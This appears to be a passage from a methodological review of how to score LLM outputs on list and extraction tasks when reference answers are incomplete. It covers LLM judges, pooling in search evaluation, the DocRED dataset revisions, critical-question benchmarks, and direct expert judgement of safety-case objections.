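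On questions that also ask for details about each item, such as its year or result, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 50.3 with the judge and 68.3 without it. Word overlap is too generous on these questions because an item with the wrong year can still share most of its words with the reference. An LLM judge is more lenient than word overlap about wording but stricter about facts, so switching to one can lower a score.

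### Rules for deciding that two answers are equivalent

Both people and LLM judges need rules for answers that are close to the reference but not the same. The instructions in Thakur and colleagues and *ListQA* cover most of the common cases:

| Difference from the reference | Verdict | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks a detail that matters | Incorrect | "December" for "December 20" | Thakur and colleagues |
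| Lacks a detail that is clear from the question | Correct | "San Francisco" for "San Francisco, California", when the question asks for a city | Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran |
| Adds a harmless detail | Correct | "December 20, in Paris" for "December 20" | Thakur and colleagues |
| Adds something false | Incorrect | "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" for "Malia", when the question asks for Barack Obama's children | Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran |
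| Adds polite padding | Correct | An answer that starts by thanking the user for the question | Thakur and colleagues |
| Gives a slightly different number | Correct if it rounds to the reference | "124k" for "120k", but not "113k" | Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran |
| Misspells a name | Correct if the person is clearly the same | "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung" | Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran |

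With rules like these, people almost always agree on how to grade answers to simple questions. Three people graded the same 1,200 trivia answers for Thakur and colleagues, and on average each agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time.

Bulian and colleagues turned the idea into a definition. An output can replace the reference answer if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. The definition is deliberately one-sided: an output that improves on the reference gets full credit, but one that leaves out something important does not. They asked their raters up to four yes-or-no questions about each pair:

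1. Is the output a completely different answer?
2. Would it tell the person asking at least as much, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

An output was equivalent if the answer to the first question was no and the answer to the second was yes. The last two questions were used to record why an output had failed.

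Extra detail is the hardest case. For a question asking which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency, the reference is "HIV/AIDS", but Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted an output that added the use of immunosuppressive medication. They could check this against the passage, whereas the judge in *ListQA* is given only the question, the reference item and the output. The judge is instructed to reject information that it cannot confirm from the reference, yet one example of a correct answer in its instructions adds a birthday to a name. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that such additions make the judge less reliable. Graders who can see the source can accept extra detail more readily.

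LLM judges have more trouble with answers that are too vague. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the best judges in Thakur and colleagues' tests, rejected 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 34% of those that gave just part of the answer. Ho and colleagues saw a similar problem with occupations. When the reference described a man as a professional wrestler, actor and hip hop musician, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted "hip hop artist", but the human grader rejected it. The correlation between Qwen's grades and human grades was 0.35 for occupations, compared with 0.90 for numbers. When answers are often incomplete, some of the increase in scores from using an LLM judge may therefore be undeserved.

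### Outputs with no counterpart in the reference

A better matcher cannot help with answers that the annotators left out. Suppose a fifth film had won the Silwerskerm Award but was missing from the Wikipedia table. If a model listed all five, one would be left over after the pairing, and *ListQA* would mark it as incorrect. An LLM judge may sometimes override a reference item that it judges to be wrong, but here it would not receive the extra film. If the model had returned four films including the missing one, the program might have paired that film with an unrelated title, and the judge would have rejected it.

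Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 481 questions and found errors in only eight (1.7%), but they compared each reference with the table it came from, so they could not have noticed items missing from the table itself. They expect such gaps to be uncommon because the questions set precise limits, such as a range of years. Such gaps are more likely in tasks where annotators have to search a long text for everything relevant.

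Even a perfect matcher can leave correct outputs counted as errors. System A, the LLM that returned 50 pairs of drugs and side effects, had an F1 of 0.556, and 12 of its 25 unmatched pairs were correct. Suppose that five of the 12 were rewordings of reference items and the annotators had missed the other seven. A perfect matcher would raise the number of matches from 25 to 30 and F1 to 60/90, or 0.67, but the seven missed pairs would still count as errors. If evaluators added them to the reference, it would grow to 47 items and F1 would be 74/97, or 0.76.

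## The case for completing the reference

If annotators left out correct answers, the most direct remedy is to add them. Evaluators can check what systems return, add the correct outputs to the reference set and publish the longer list for everyone to use. They keep F1 and the convenience of a fixed list, but they have to do much more checking in advance.

Researchers in document search have built reference sets from systems' outputs for decades and have measured the problems that gaps in those sets cause.

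### Pooling in document search

In the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s, people could judge every document for every topic, because the collection had only 1,400 documents and 225 topics. Later collections are far too large for that. AQUAINT, which NIST used in 2005, has over a million news stories and 50 topics, so judging everything would take more than 50 million decisions.

The usual solution is pooling, which Karen Spärck Jones and van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, describe how it works:

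1. Several research groups run their systems on the same topics.
2. For each topic, the organisers take the top documents from each system, often the first 100, and merge them into one pool.
3. Assessors judge every document in the pool.
4. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant, although nobody has looked at it.

The last step is reasonable if there are many different systems, because together they should find most of the relevant documents. Nearly everything they leave out should then be irrelevant.

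*How Reliable Are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) tested this on collections from TREC, NIST's annual series of search evaluations. Many relevant documents had probably never entered the pools, so published recall was too high, but comparisons between systems still appeared reliable.

One of Zobel's tests simulates evaluating a system after the pool has closed. The evaluator takes a system that contributed to the pool, deletes the relevant documents that only this system found, and scores it again. Scores changed by an average of 0.5% for one TREC collection and 2.2% for another. Buckley and colleagues regard differences of that size as noise, because using different assessors can change scores by as much.

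### Why a system outside the pool is at a disadvantage

A single system can lose much more than the average. When Buckley and colleagues repeated the test on AQUAINT, one system's score fell by 23%, from 0.266 to 0.202. Most systems searched for the words of the topic, but this one used up to 250 terms from documents that assessors had judged relevant to the same topics in an older collection. It put 2,750 documents into the pool, about 405 of which were relevant and had not been contributed by any other system.

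Buckley and colleagues attribute the system's unusual finds to the size of the collection. As a collection grows, documents that contain the topic's title words fill the pool and squeeze out relevant documents that use other words. Quality does not explain the finds, because the system was only slightly better than the median. If the system had arrived a year later, its score would have suffered only because it searched differently.

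Newer search models had the same problem with TREC-COVID, a collection about the coronavirus pandemic. Some, which compare texts by meaning rather than by shared words, returned many documents that were not in the pool. Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues report in *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* that about 25% of these unjudged documents turned out to be relevant, compared with 37% of those in the original pool.

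Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, point out that the common measures treat a document that an assessor rejected in the same way as one that no assessor saw. They propose a measure called bpref, which ignores unjudged documents:

bpref = (1 / R) × sum over relevant documents of (1 − rejected documents ranked higher / R)

R is the number of known relevant documents, and only the first R rejected documents in the ranking count. Suppose a topic has two known relevant documents and a system returns five documents in this order: unjudged, relevant, rejected, unjudged, relevant. The first relevant document has no rejected document above it and contributes 1. The second has one above it and contributes 1 − 1/2. The bpref score is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and removing the two unjudged documents would not change it. Ordinary precision would be 2/5, or 0.40.

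Buckley and Voorhees tested bpref by discarding judgments at random and ranking the systems again. The ranking stayed essentially the same until half of the judgments were gone in one collection and three quarters in another. Rankings by the common measures generally changed sooner. But real gaps are not random, and Buckley and Voorhees warn that a good system with a new approach might return more unjudged documents than the others, and that bpref might not treat it fairly.

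### DocRED and its successors

The best-documented attempt to complete a reference for extraction is the DocRED series, which covers relations in whole documents. Each fact is a *triplet* of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "composer" and a person. A document that mentions 20 people, places and dates in total has 380 ordered pairs, and each pair could be linked by any of several dozen relations, so no annotator can consider every possible triplet.

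*Re2-DocRED* (Heng, Tong and Wong, 2026) traces the history of the series from DocRED, which Yao and colleagues released in 2019. They relied on distant supervision, which assumes that if a database (here Wikidata) links two things, a text that mentions both states the link. People checked only part of the result. DocRED therefore contained many wrong triplets and lacked many correct ones.

For Re-DocRED (2022), Tan and colleagues had three trained models propose missing triplets, and annotators refined the proposals. They kept everything already in DocRED.

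Li, Jia and Zheng then noted that Re-DocRED had inherited DocRED's mix of relations, so it still covered rare relations poorly. For DocGNRE (2023), they had GPT-3.5 propose further triplets and used a second model to verify them, and people checked the additions to the test set. Heng and colleagues found that this set had large gaps too. The test set has grown as follows:

| Version of the test set | Source of the new triplets | Triplets |
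|---|---|---|
| Re-DocRED | Trained models and annotators | 17,448 |
| DocGNRE | GPT-3.5 and annotators | 19,526 |
| Re2-DocRED, rules only | Logical rules | 24,933 |
| Re2-DocRED, complete | Logical rules, newer LLMs and annotators | 29,268 |

The complete version has 49.9% more triplets than DocGNRE and 68% more than Re-DocRED.

### How Re2-DocRED found the missing triplets

Heng and colleagues did not ask an LLM to list the facts in a document. Their pipeline, SiftingLogic, generates a very large number of candidates and then eliminates nearly all of them:

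1. A small LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, picks the relations that might occur in the document and lists the people, organisations, places, dates and other things it mentions.
2. A program combines these into every triplet whose types fit the relation.
3. The small LLM checks each candidate against constraints taken from the relation's definition. For "composer", the subject must be a musical composition, and the object must be a person but not a lyricist.
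4. The small LLM turns to a sentence version of each remaining candidate, such as "this person is the composer of the music for this work", and decides whether the document supports it.
5. A larger LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, repeats both checks.

Only 2.3% of the candidates from step 2 remained after step 5. Even then, the pipeline's precision was about 33%, counting a triplet as correct if it was already in the dataset or if all the human annotators accepted it.

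Five annotators, all colleagues of the researchers, checked the surviving triplets. They saw the document with the subject and object highlighted, along with the relation's definition, and marked each triplet as correct or incorrect. Their agreement was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Heng and colleagues kept a triplet only if all five annotators accepted it. They kept 79% of the triplets that at least one annotator accepted. A majority vote would have kept 94%, or about 18% more triplets. The strict rule makes sense for a reference set, because a wrong entry would penalise every later system that correctly left it out. But Heng and colleagues probably rejected some correct triplets as a result.

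GPT-4o mini then removed triplets that repeated something already in DocGNRE, and a program applied two kinds of rules to the combined set. An inverse rule reverses a relation, so if a band "has part" a guitarist, the guitarist is "part of" the band. A co-occurrence rule adds a relation that always accompanies another. For example, if a city is the capital of a country, such a rule might add that the city is located in that country.

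The rules supplied about 77% of the 9,742 new triplets. They added 5,407 when applied to DocGNRE's test set on their own, an increase of 27.7%. The pipeline on its own added about 2,240, or 11.5%. The remaining 2,100 or so appeared only when Heng and colleagues also applied the rules to the triplets the pipeline had added. Growth varied widely by relation. The number of "point in time" triplets rose almost twelvefold and the number of "location" triplets more than fivefold, while "performer" grew by only a third.

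The training data grew by 29%, or 24,810 triplets, all of them from rules.

### What the fuller data did to AutoRE's scores

To see how much the gaps mattered, Heng and colleagues trained AutoRE, an LLM-based system for relation extraction, once on Re-DocRED and once on their fuller training data. They then scored both versions on Re-DocRED's test set before and after expanding it with the rules. These are the results in percent, with F1 calculated from the published precision and recall:

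| Training data | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.6 | 48.3 | 55.6 |
| Fuller | Original | 47.5 | 50.0 | 48.7 |
| Original | Revised | 66.6 | 38.2 | 48.6 |
| Fuller | Revised | 65.9 | 51.8 | 58.0 |

On the original test set, training on fuller data seems to do harm, since precision falls from 65.6% to 47.5%. On the revised test set, the same model has a precision of 65.9% and the better F1. If the revised test set is right, an evaluator with only the original would have picked the wrong model. Two other systems, TaG and REBEL, showed a similar pattern.

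The revision added 4,844 triplets to the test set. Judging by the scores, the model with the fuller training data had produced about 2,800 of them, but the other model had produced only about 100. The other model had learned to leave out the kinds of triplets missing from its training labels, so it gained little when the revision added them to the test set.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Heng and colleagues used the same rules to expand the training data and the test set. AutoRE learned to return inverse relations, which count as correct in the revised test set. Those outputs are correct if the rules are sound, and counting them as errors was harsh. But a user who knows that the band has the guitarist as a member learns nothing from the reversed statement. The designers of REDFM, a multilingual relation dataset, deliberately record only one direction. Much of the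 difference between 47.5% and 65.9% may therefore reflect a convention about what to list rather than facts that annotators overlooked.

The pipeline's triplets are a better test of whether overlooked facts explain AutoRE's unmatched outputs. When Heng and colleagues added them to the rule-expanded DocGNRE test set and applied the rules again, the reference grew by another 4,335 triplets, but the precision of the model trained on the fuller data rose only from 66.7% to 67.1%. Either most of the model's remaining unmatched outputs were errors, or the pipeline had found different facts from the ones AutoRE found.

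Recall fell at the same step, from 46.7% to 39.9%, so it had been too high when measured against the smaller reference. The same was true for system A, the LLM that lists drugs and side effects.

Heng and colleagues also used the pipeline on REDFM's Mandarin test set, this time without the rules and with three annotators. The number of triplets rose from 663 to 1,391. The precision of mREBEL, a model that other researchers had trained on earlier data, rose from 41% to 52%, and its recall fell from 45% to 23%. The gain in precision is hard to interpret, since the recall figures imply that the number of matches rose by only about 8%. The clear fall in recall lowered F1 from 43 to 32.

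### Critical questions

In the DocRED series, a checker can compare each addition with a sentence in the document. This is harder when the reference contains ideas rather than facts, such as *critical questions*, whose answers could weaken an argument. If someone argues that sunscreen is unnecessary in May because Dr Smith says so, a critical question is whether Dr Smith is an expert in skin care.

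Argumentation theorists have compiled lists of such questions for common types of argument. In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) used these as templates to produce 129 questions about 21 passages from political debates. They also had two LLMs from 2023, Llama 2 13B and Zephyr 13B, write questions about the same passages.

The LLMs wrote 495 questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri discarded those that were irrelevant to the passage and linked the rest to particular arguments where they could. They counted a question as valid if its answer could make the argument less acceptable. This left 207 valid question-argument pairs, from 137 different questions.

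Only 52 of the 207 valid LLM questions (25%) were in the theory-derived sets. If those sets had been the reference, the other 155 would have counted as errors, including 34 that asked for a clearer definition of a term, a type of question the theory-derived sets did not contain. The theory-derived sets had 23 questions about exceptions to a rule, compared with seven from the LLMs. Calvo Figueras and Agerri concluded that a reference should combine both sources.

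They did this on a larger scale in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025), which has 220 passages and about 5,000 questions. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid, so the reference includes bad questions as well as good ones. The scoring program finds the reference question closest to the model's output and gives the output the same label. If nothing is close enough, the program labels the output "not able to evaluate", which keeps unjudged questions separate from those a person has rejected.

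When Calvo Figueras and Agerri scored questions from two LLMs against a test set of 34 passages, about 35% matched none of the references. Most of these were not useful, but some were. A competition on the same test set then supplied more references. Thirteen submissions had each provided three questions per passage, and people had judged all 1,326 of them. Adding these raised the average number of references per passage from about 24 to 69, and the share of useful questions that the scoring missed fell from almost 10% to 5%.

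The scores also came closer to human judgement. Calvo Figueras and Agerri measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance. Kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.41 when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the matching. It reached 0.48 with a simpler program that measures similarity of meaning, but did not improve with Gemma 2 9B, a small LLM. Kappa between two human annotators was 0.54.

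Without any references, LLMs did much worse. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave them the annotation guidelines and asked them to label the questions directly, kappa was never above 0.1. These were 2024 models, so newer ones may do better.

The winning team's results indicate how many points a system can lose when the reference is too short. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) reports three submissions with automatic scores between 36.3 and 50.0 out of 100. The program could not evaluate 28% to 36% of the questions. After the organisers judged those questions by hand, the best submission scored 67.6.

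### Scoring against the best of several references

When a reference offers several acceptable versions of an answer, the scoring program needs a rule for combining them. The usual rule is to compare the output with each version and keep the highest score, as *SQuAD* does. Oh, Go and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References*, write it as:

score = maximum over *i* of M(reference *i*, output)

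M can be any similarity measure. Oh and colleagues applied the rule to quiz questions that models had written about a passage. Each question had one reference, which they had ChatGPT paraphrase 20 times.

In one case, the reference was "What does it mean if energy is sustainable?" and the output was "What is the definition of sustainable energy?" BLEU-4, which looks for shared sequences of up to four words, scored the output 0. Adding paraphrases of the reference raised the score to 1, because one of them was identical to the output. Over the whole dataset, the correlation between BLEU-4 and human ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.36. The correlation for BLEURT, a model trained to predict human ratings, started higher and rose less, from 0.47 to 0.50. About five references gave most of the benefit.

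The drawback is that an extra reference can raise a score but never lower it, even if the output is wrong. With BLEU-4, outputs that people had accepted gained 0.23 on average and those they had rejected gained only 0.04. With METEOR, another measure of word overlap, the gains were almost equal, at 0.10 and 0.09. In a sample of 50 paraphrases, about 8% were wrong because they no longer had the same answer as the original question.

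Like looser matching, adding paraphrases to the reference helps with rewordings but not with omissions. In a list task, evaluators also have to attach each paraphrase to its original item instead of adding it as a new item.

### New gaps and unfair additions

Critics of this approach can point out that no reference in the DocRED series has proved complete. Each revision added thousands of triplets that the previous one lacked, and Re2-DocRED is unlikely to be the last. Its unanimity rule excluded triplets that four out of five annotators had accepted, and about a third of AutoRE's outputs still match nothing in the largest version.

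More seriously, additions favour the systems that supplied them. Suppose system B also returned 50 pairs of drugs and side effects and matched 25 of the annotators' 40, giving it the same F1 as system A, 0.556. Evaluators then check only system A's outputs and add its 12 correct pairs to the reference, none of which system B returned. System A's F1 rises to 0.73, while system B's falls to 50/102, or 0.49. If system B had 12 different correct pairs among its own unmatched outputs and the evaluators added those too, both systems would score 74/114, or 0.65, so the gap came entirely from checking only system A.

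Heng and colleagues' results contain a real example. On DocGNRE's original test set, AutoRE with the fuller training data had a recall of 46.0%, and SiftingLogic with the rules had 23.4%. When triplets that SiftingLogic itself had found were added to the test set, AutoRE's recall fell to 39.9% and SiftingLogic's rose to 49.4%, so the order reversed although neither system had changed. Heng and colleagues sensibly used the original test set to compare SiftingLogic with the GPT-3.5 method behind DocGNRE. On that set, SiftingLogic found 19.0% of the triplets without the rules, and the older method found 15.3%.

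Defenders reply that an incomplete reference can still rank systems correctly if its gaps affect all systems about equally. NIST's summary of Zobel's work supports this, reporting that the relevant documents the pools missed were spread roughly evenly across systems, though very unevenly across topics. This requires many different systems to contribute to the pool. The 13 submissions to the critical-questions competition come closer to meeting that condition than the single pipeline behind Re2-DocRED. But AQUAINT's pool would have undervalued one system by 23%, even though it drew on 50 sets of results.

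Evaluators can use Zobel's test to measure the problem, by scoring each contributor with and without the items that only it supplied. A large difference suggests that new systems with a similar approach will score too low.

Evaluators can also stop treating unjudged outputs as wrong. Fröbe and colleagues describe several options for document search, such as leaving unjudged documents out of the calculation or reporting a lower and an upper bound. Leaving unjudged documents out often makes a system look better than it is, and the bounds can be very far apart. For system A, the bounds on precision before any checking would be 0.50 and 1. Measures such as bpref also need a record of rejected items. The critical-questions benchmark has one, but most extraction datasets list only correct answers. Evaluators who extend a reference could also publish the outputs they rejected, so nobody has to check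 them again.

Another option is to correct the existing judgments by computer. *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, 2007) did this for pools biased against some systems, and its method gave more accurate results than bpref.

More recently, researchers have used LLMs to judge the documents a new system returns from outside the pool. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections*, Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested this on searches in which a user asks a series of related questions. They removed one system's unique documents from the pool, had an LLM judge them, and compared the system's new rank with its original one. GPT-3.5 agreed poorly with human assessors and moved systems further from their original ranks. Llama 3.1 8B agreed much better after training on some of the human judgments, and made the comparison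 with the older systems fairer.

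## The case for judging each output directly

Someone has to read an output and decide whether it is correct before evaluators can add it to a reference. Some researchers treat this check as the evaluation. They accept an output if the source supports it and it follows the task rules, even if no annotator thought of it. They still need these judgments when they summarise the results with a score.

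Judging each output directly is sometimes the only option. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) deals with LLMs that review assurance cases, the structured arguments engineers write to show that a system is safe. This task has no public reference, partly because the material is confidential, so two researchers rated the LLMs' reviews by hand.

### Why read the outputs

F1 does not show why an output failed. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi et al., 2025) notes that developers often skip reading failed outputs because it takes time and because they rely too much on scores. Chirkova and colleagues described the main problem in each of 297 failed outputs from 12 datasets. For one set of biomedical questions, the most common problem was that the answer did not match the reference word for word, so the developers of that system would have needed to improve the scoring program rather than the model.

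Reading individual cases can also show where to look for more errors, which an error rate alone does not. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether text from a medical language model disclosed a patient's diagnosis. A person checked 300 of the judge's verdicts and found that 19 of the 51 positive ones were wrong. In 15 of those 19, the judge had cited only symptoms as evidence. The researchers then reviewed every positive verdict based only on symptoms and reversed 890 of the 1,084 that concerned the model's outputs.

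Judging an answer also seems easier than noticing that one is missing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this with answer keys built from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The researchers added two wrong entries to one version of each key and deleted two correct entries from another, then asked LLMs from 2024 to repair both. The largest model caught 86% of the wrong entries but restored only 38% of the missing ones. The smallest caught 71% and restored 10%. If people are similar, an annotator who left an answer out may still recognise it as correct when an LLM returns it.

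Models are still unreliable at this easier task. When the key was already correct, the largest model deleted about one entry from it on average, and the smallest deleted about two.

### How to inspect a sample

The following procedure combines steps from several studies:

1. Settle the rules on other material. For *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), an LLM listed the legal questions that judges had decided in court judgments. Two experts wrote the guidelines for checking its lists over two trial rounds, using judgments outside the test set. This keeps checkers from adjusting the rules to suit the outputs they are about to judge.
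2. Draw a random sample of the unmatched outputs. Peisakhovsky and colleagues read 100 false positives for each model. If the outputs fall into distinct groups, the sample should cover each one. The 300 medical texts, for example, included 50 for each of six diagnoses.
3. Hide where each output came from. Evaluators can also mix in some reference items, so that checkers cannot assume that everything they read came from an LLM. If the checkers reject many of the reference items, either the reference is poor or their rules are stricter than the annotators' were.
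4. Read the source and the output together, starting with the source. *KLEAR* (2026), a project that adapts LLM tests for Korean, has an LLM audit each multiple-choice question. Its instructions are to solve the question before considering the proposed answer. People can do the same, since a plausible output can influence how they read the source.
5. Have at least two people judge each output independently and give a reason. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri's annotators called a critical question invalid, they had to pick one of five reasons, such as faulty reasoning or no connection to the text.
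6. Measure agreement, then settle the disagreements. For *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), two annotators independently labelled each of 110 randomly chosen papers, and a third annotator decided where they differed.
7. Keep a separate class for outputs that the checkers cannot decide.

Evaluators often drop undecidable outputs, which can distort the result. Chirkova and colleagues told annotators to skip cases where the reference looked wrong or where they lacked the expertise to judge the answer. Skipping these cases made sense for collecting clear examples of failure, but in an estimate of *v*, the share of unmatched outputs that are correct, it would remove many of the cases where the output is right and the reference is wrong.

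Suppose the checkers of system A's 25 unmatched pairs of drugs and side effects accept 12, reject 10 and cannot decide on three. Dropping the three gives a *v* of 12/22, or 0.55. Keeping them shows how much the result depends on them, since *v* then ranges from 12/25 to 15/25, or 0.48 to 0.60, and precision from 0.74 to 0.80.

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, judged an LLM's answers without a reference set. They described a water heater to an early version of ChatGPT and asked 78 questions about what could go wrong, such as whether opening a valve too early could overheat the water. Both researchers then labelled every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

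After discussing their codes, they reached a kappa of 0.89. They had a rule for each remaining kind of disagreement:

| One reviewer's code | The other's code | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | Correct but not useful | Correct and useful |
| Correct but not useful | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Correct and useful | Incorrect | Indeterminate, left out of the results |

For the simplest heater, 49% of the coded words were correct and useful and 11% were incorrect. For the most complex one, the figures were 28% and 36%. These results are too old to indicate what LLMs can do now, but they show that evaluators can compare performance across conditions without a list of right answers.

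### CoDefeater's overlooked objections

*CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) combined a reference set with direct judgement. It used GPT-3.5, now several generations old, to find objections to assurance cases. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. For example, one defeater for the claim that a drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission is that the battery monitor may be inaccurate.

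They worked with two assurance cases. One, with 61 claims and 103 recorded objections, concerns the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own particle beams. The other concerns the drone battery and has six claims and 20 objections, written by a team member who knew the subject. They gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time and told it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the unique objections. They gave it no examples and no further information about either system.

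Two researchers independently compared its answers with the recorded objections and rated each match as complete, partial or none. They then discussed their ratings. If one still saw a complete match and the other a partial one, they recorded a partial match. If one still saw no match and the other saw a complete or partial one, they discarded the item, which happened once.

GPT-3.5 fully identified more than half of the recorded objections in each case and partly identified more than a third. It missed 17. It was particularly weak at identifying objections to assumptions within a claim. For example, one CERN claim relied on monitoring a 10 MHz signal, and GPT-3.5 did not identify the objection that this might be the wrong signal to monitor.

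Kappa between the two researchers was 0.81, which is high, but they appear to have calculated it after their discussion, so they probably agreed less often when working alone.

Those results measure recall. To find out whether GPT-3.5 could also add something new, Gohar and colleagues kept asking it for more objections to the drone battery case, where they had the expertise to judge the answers. They accepted an objection as "reasonable" if it "could reasonably be in the ground truth" and the annotator had overlooked it. Five passed:

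- a component on the drone fails and drains the battery
- an emergency elsewhere forces the drone to fly for longer
- the drone misses a waypoint and the pilot has to go back to it
- the drone uses extra power while trying to recover a lost GPS signal
- the drone repeatedly has to dodge something, such as attacking birds

Gohar and colleagues were especially interested in the bird attacks because they are common and dangerous. Adding the five objections would expand the reference from 20 to 25, so the original list contained at most 80% of the reasonable objections now known.

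However, Gohar and colleagues do not report how many additional objections they rejected. There must have been some, because they mention that GPT-3.5 also produced redundant and far-fetched ones. Without the number, nobody can calculate *v*, corrected precision or corrected F1. If GPT-3.5 offered ten new objections, *v* was 0.5, and if it offered 100, *v* was 0.05. The experiment shows that an LLM can find good objections that an expert missed, but not that its unmatched objections are usually good.

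The acceptance test is also lenient. An objection passes if an expert might have listed it, and an expert might have listed many things, including weak objections. The people who proposed the method applied the test themselves, and they knew that the objections came from an LLM.

### Seven questions about an output

Other studies use more precise criteria. The table below combines them into seven questions, though no single study uses all seven. The right-hand column lists suggested ways to score an output that fails.

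| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the source support it? | Count it as a true error |
| Does it fit the task definition? | Count it as a true error for this task, even if it is true |
| Is it specific enough to be wrong? | Give no credit |
| Is it new rather than a restatement? | Link it to the existing item and do not count it twice |
| Is it at the right level of detail? | Follow the task rules on splitting and merging |
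| Would it matter to the user? | Record it as correct but not useful |
| Can somebody verify it independently? | Leave it undecidable |

The basic test for an extracted output is whether the source supports it, but this test needs adjusting for objections and questions, which are meant to go beyond the text. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's rules reject a critical question that introduces concepts absent from the passage. That rule would exclude the objection about birds, because the claim about the battery does not mention them. For a safety argument, it makes more sense to ask whether the source makes the claim being challenged and whether it already answers the objection.

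What belongs on the list depends on how the task is defined. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a reviewer compared passages that an LLM had pulled from research documents with an earlier extraction by hand. A new passage counted as relevant if it fell within the scope of the item in question, and as "misclassified" if it belonged under another item. A single sentence can change the scope. Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that the water heater had no dangerous events other than those they had listed. In trials without that sentence, ChatGPT suggested that the water could freeze, a reasonable concern but outside the analysis they wanted.

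An output can be too vague to be wrong. Calvo Figueras and Agerri's annotators rejected questions general enough to fit any text. *ARGOS* (2026) tested ways of generating dangerous scenarios for robots, and human raters labelled scenarios "Correct Nonsense" if they were logically structured but generic and repetitive. On one measure, an LLM judge gave the method that produced these scenarios an average of 6.66, while people gave it 5.29.

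*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) describes a finer scale. Two reviewers had scored 172 objections from GPT-4 on three components: what the flaw is, where it lies and why it matters. Each component got 0 if it was absent or did not meet the requirements, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. The reviewers almost never gave a 0 for why the flaw matters, but they disagreed on this component for 69 of the 172 objections, mostly over whether the reason was generic or specific. Evaluators who use this test therefore need to give checkers examples of both.

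Precise numbers do not make a statement specific in the relevant sense. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an argument that a drone is safe because gusts are forecast at 17.9 metres per second and the limit is 18. Forecasts are unlikely to be that accurate.

Repetition is common enough to need its own rule. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026), five LLMs wrote 84 security requirements for simulated networks, but only 27 were left after the researchers merged those that overlapped. Diemert and Weber coded repeated information as correct but not useful. An output can also restate the claim it is meant to support or attack, as in Gohar and colleagues' example "The battery won't fail if the battery works correctly".

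Rohlinger and colleagues measure novelty automatically, by how little an objection resembles earlier ones. This can help find duplicates, but an irrelevant objection would score well. Novelty should therefore count only after an output has passed the other tests.

The right level of detail is partly a convention. *From Judgments to Issues* defines a legal issue as a question that the judge explicitly decided by interpreting or applying a legal source, with enough argument to fill in the required fields. Even with that definition, two experts sometimes divided the same judgment into slightly different sets of issues. The scoping-review study counted several short passages as a single match if they overlapped with one longer passage in the earlier extraction. Without such a rule, a model can seem to have found more just because it splits its answers more finely.

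Whether an output is useful depends on who uses it. *LLMs as Judges* defines a useful review as one that the developer of the argument would find helpful or insightful. Diemert and Weber judged usefulness separately from correctness and counted an output as useful even if only one of them found it so, since another analyst might too. They also point out that a wrong answer can be useful if it exposes an unstated assumption in the system description. That is a good reason to show such an answer to an engineer, but not to count it as correct.

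Finally, a checker needs a way to tell whether the output is right. The five experts who rated the 27 security requirements considered them necessary in 98.5% of ratings, but found it clear how to test them in only 44.4%. Evaluators who asked only whether the requirements seemed necessary would have accepted nearly all of them. *KLEAR* allows for doubt by having its auditor label each answer option as correct, incorrect or ambiguous and give the deciding reason.

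### Three objections judged

The objections below show how the questions work together. The first is the one about birds, which Gohar and colleagues accepted. The second is hypothetical. They noted that GPT-3.5 sometimes raised far-fetched objections, such as budget constraints, so suppose it had said that budget constraints might leave the drone without enough charge to complete its mission.

The third, as Rohlinger and colleagues report it, is GPT-4's objection that the CERN argument relies entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss, so a fault in that system could be serious. The answers in the table are illustrative, except that Gohar and colleagues did accept the first objection.

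| Question | Attacking birds | Budget constraints | Beam-loss monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source? | Yes, the claim depends on how much power the flight uses | No, nothing connects the budget to the charge on a given flight | Unclear, another part of the argument may describe a backup |
| Within the task? | Yes, it is a reason why the claim could be false | Barely | Yes |
| Specific enough? | Yes, it describes how the battery would run down | No, it would fit almost any claim | Partly, it names the system but not the fault |
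| New? | Yes, it was not among the 20 recorded objections | Yes | Unclear without the recorded objections |
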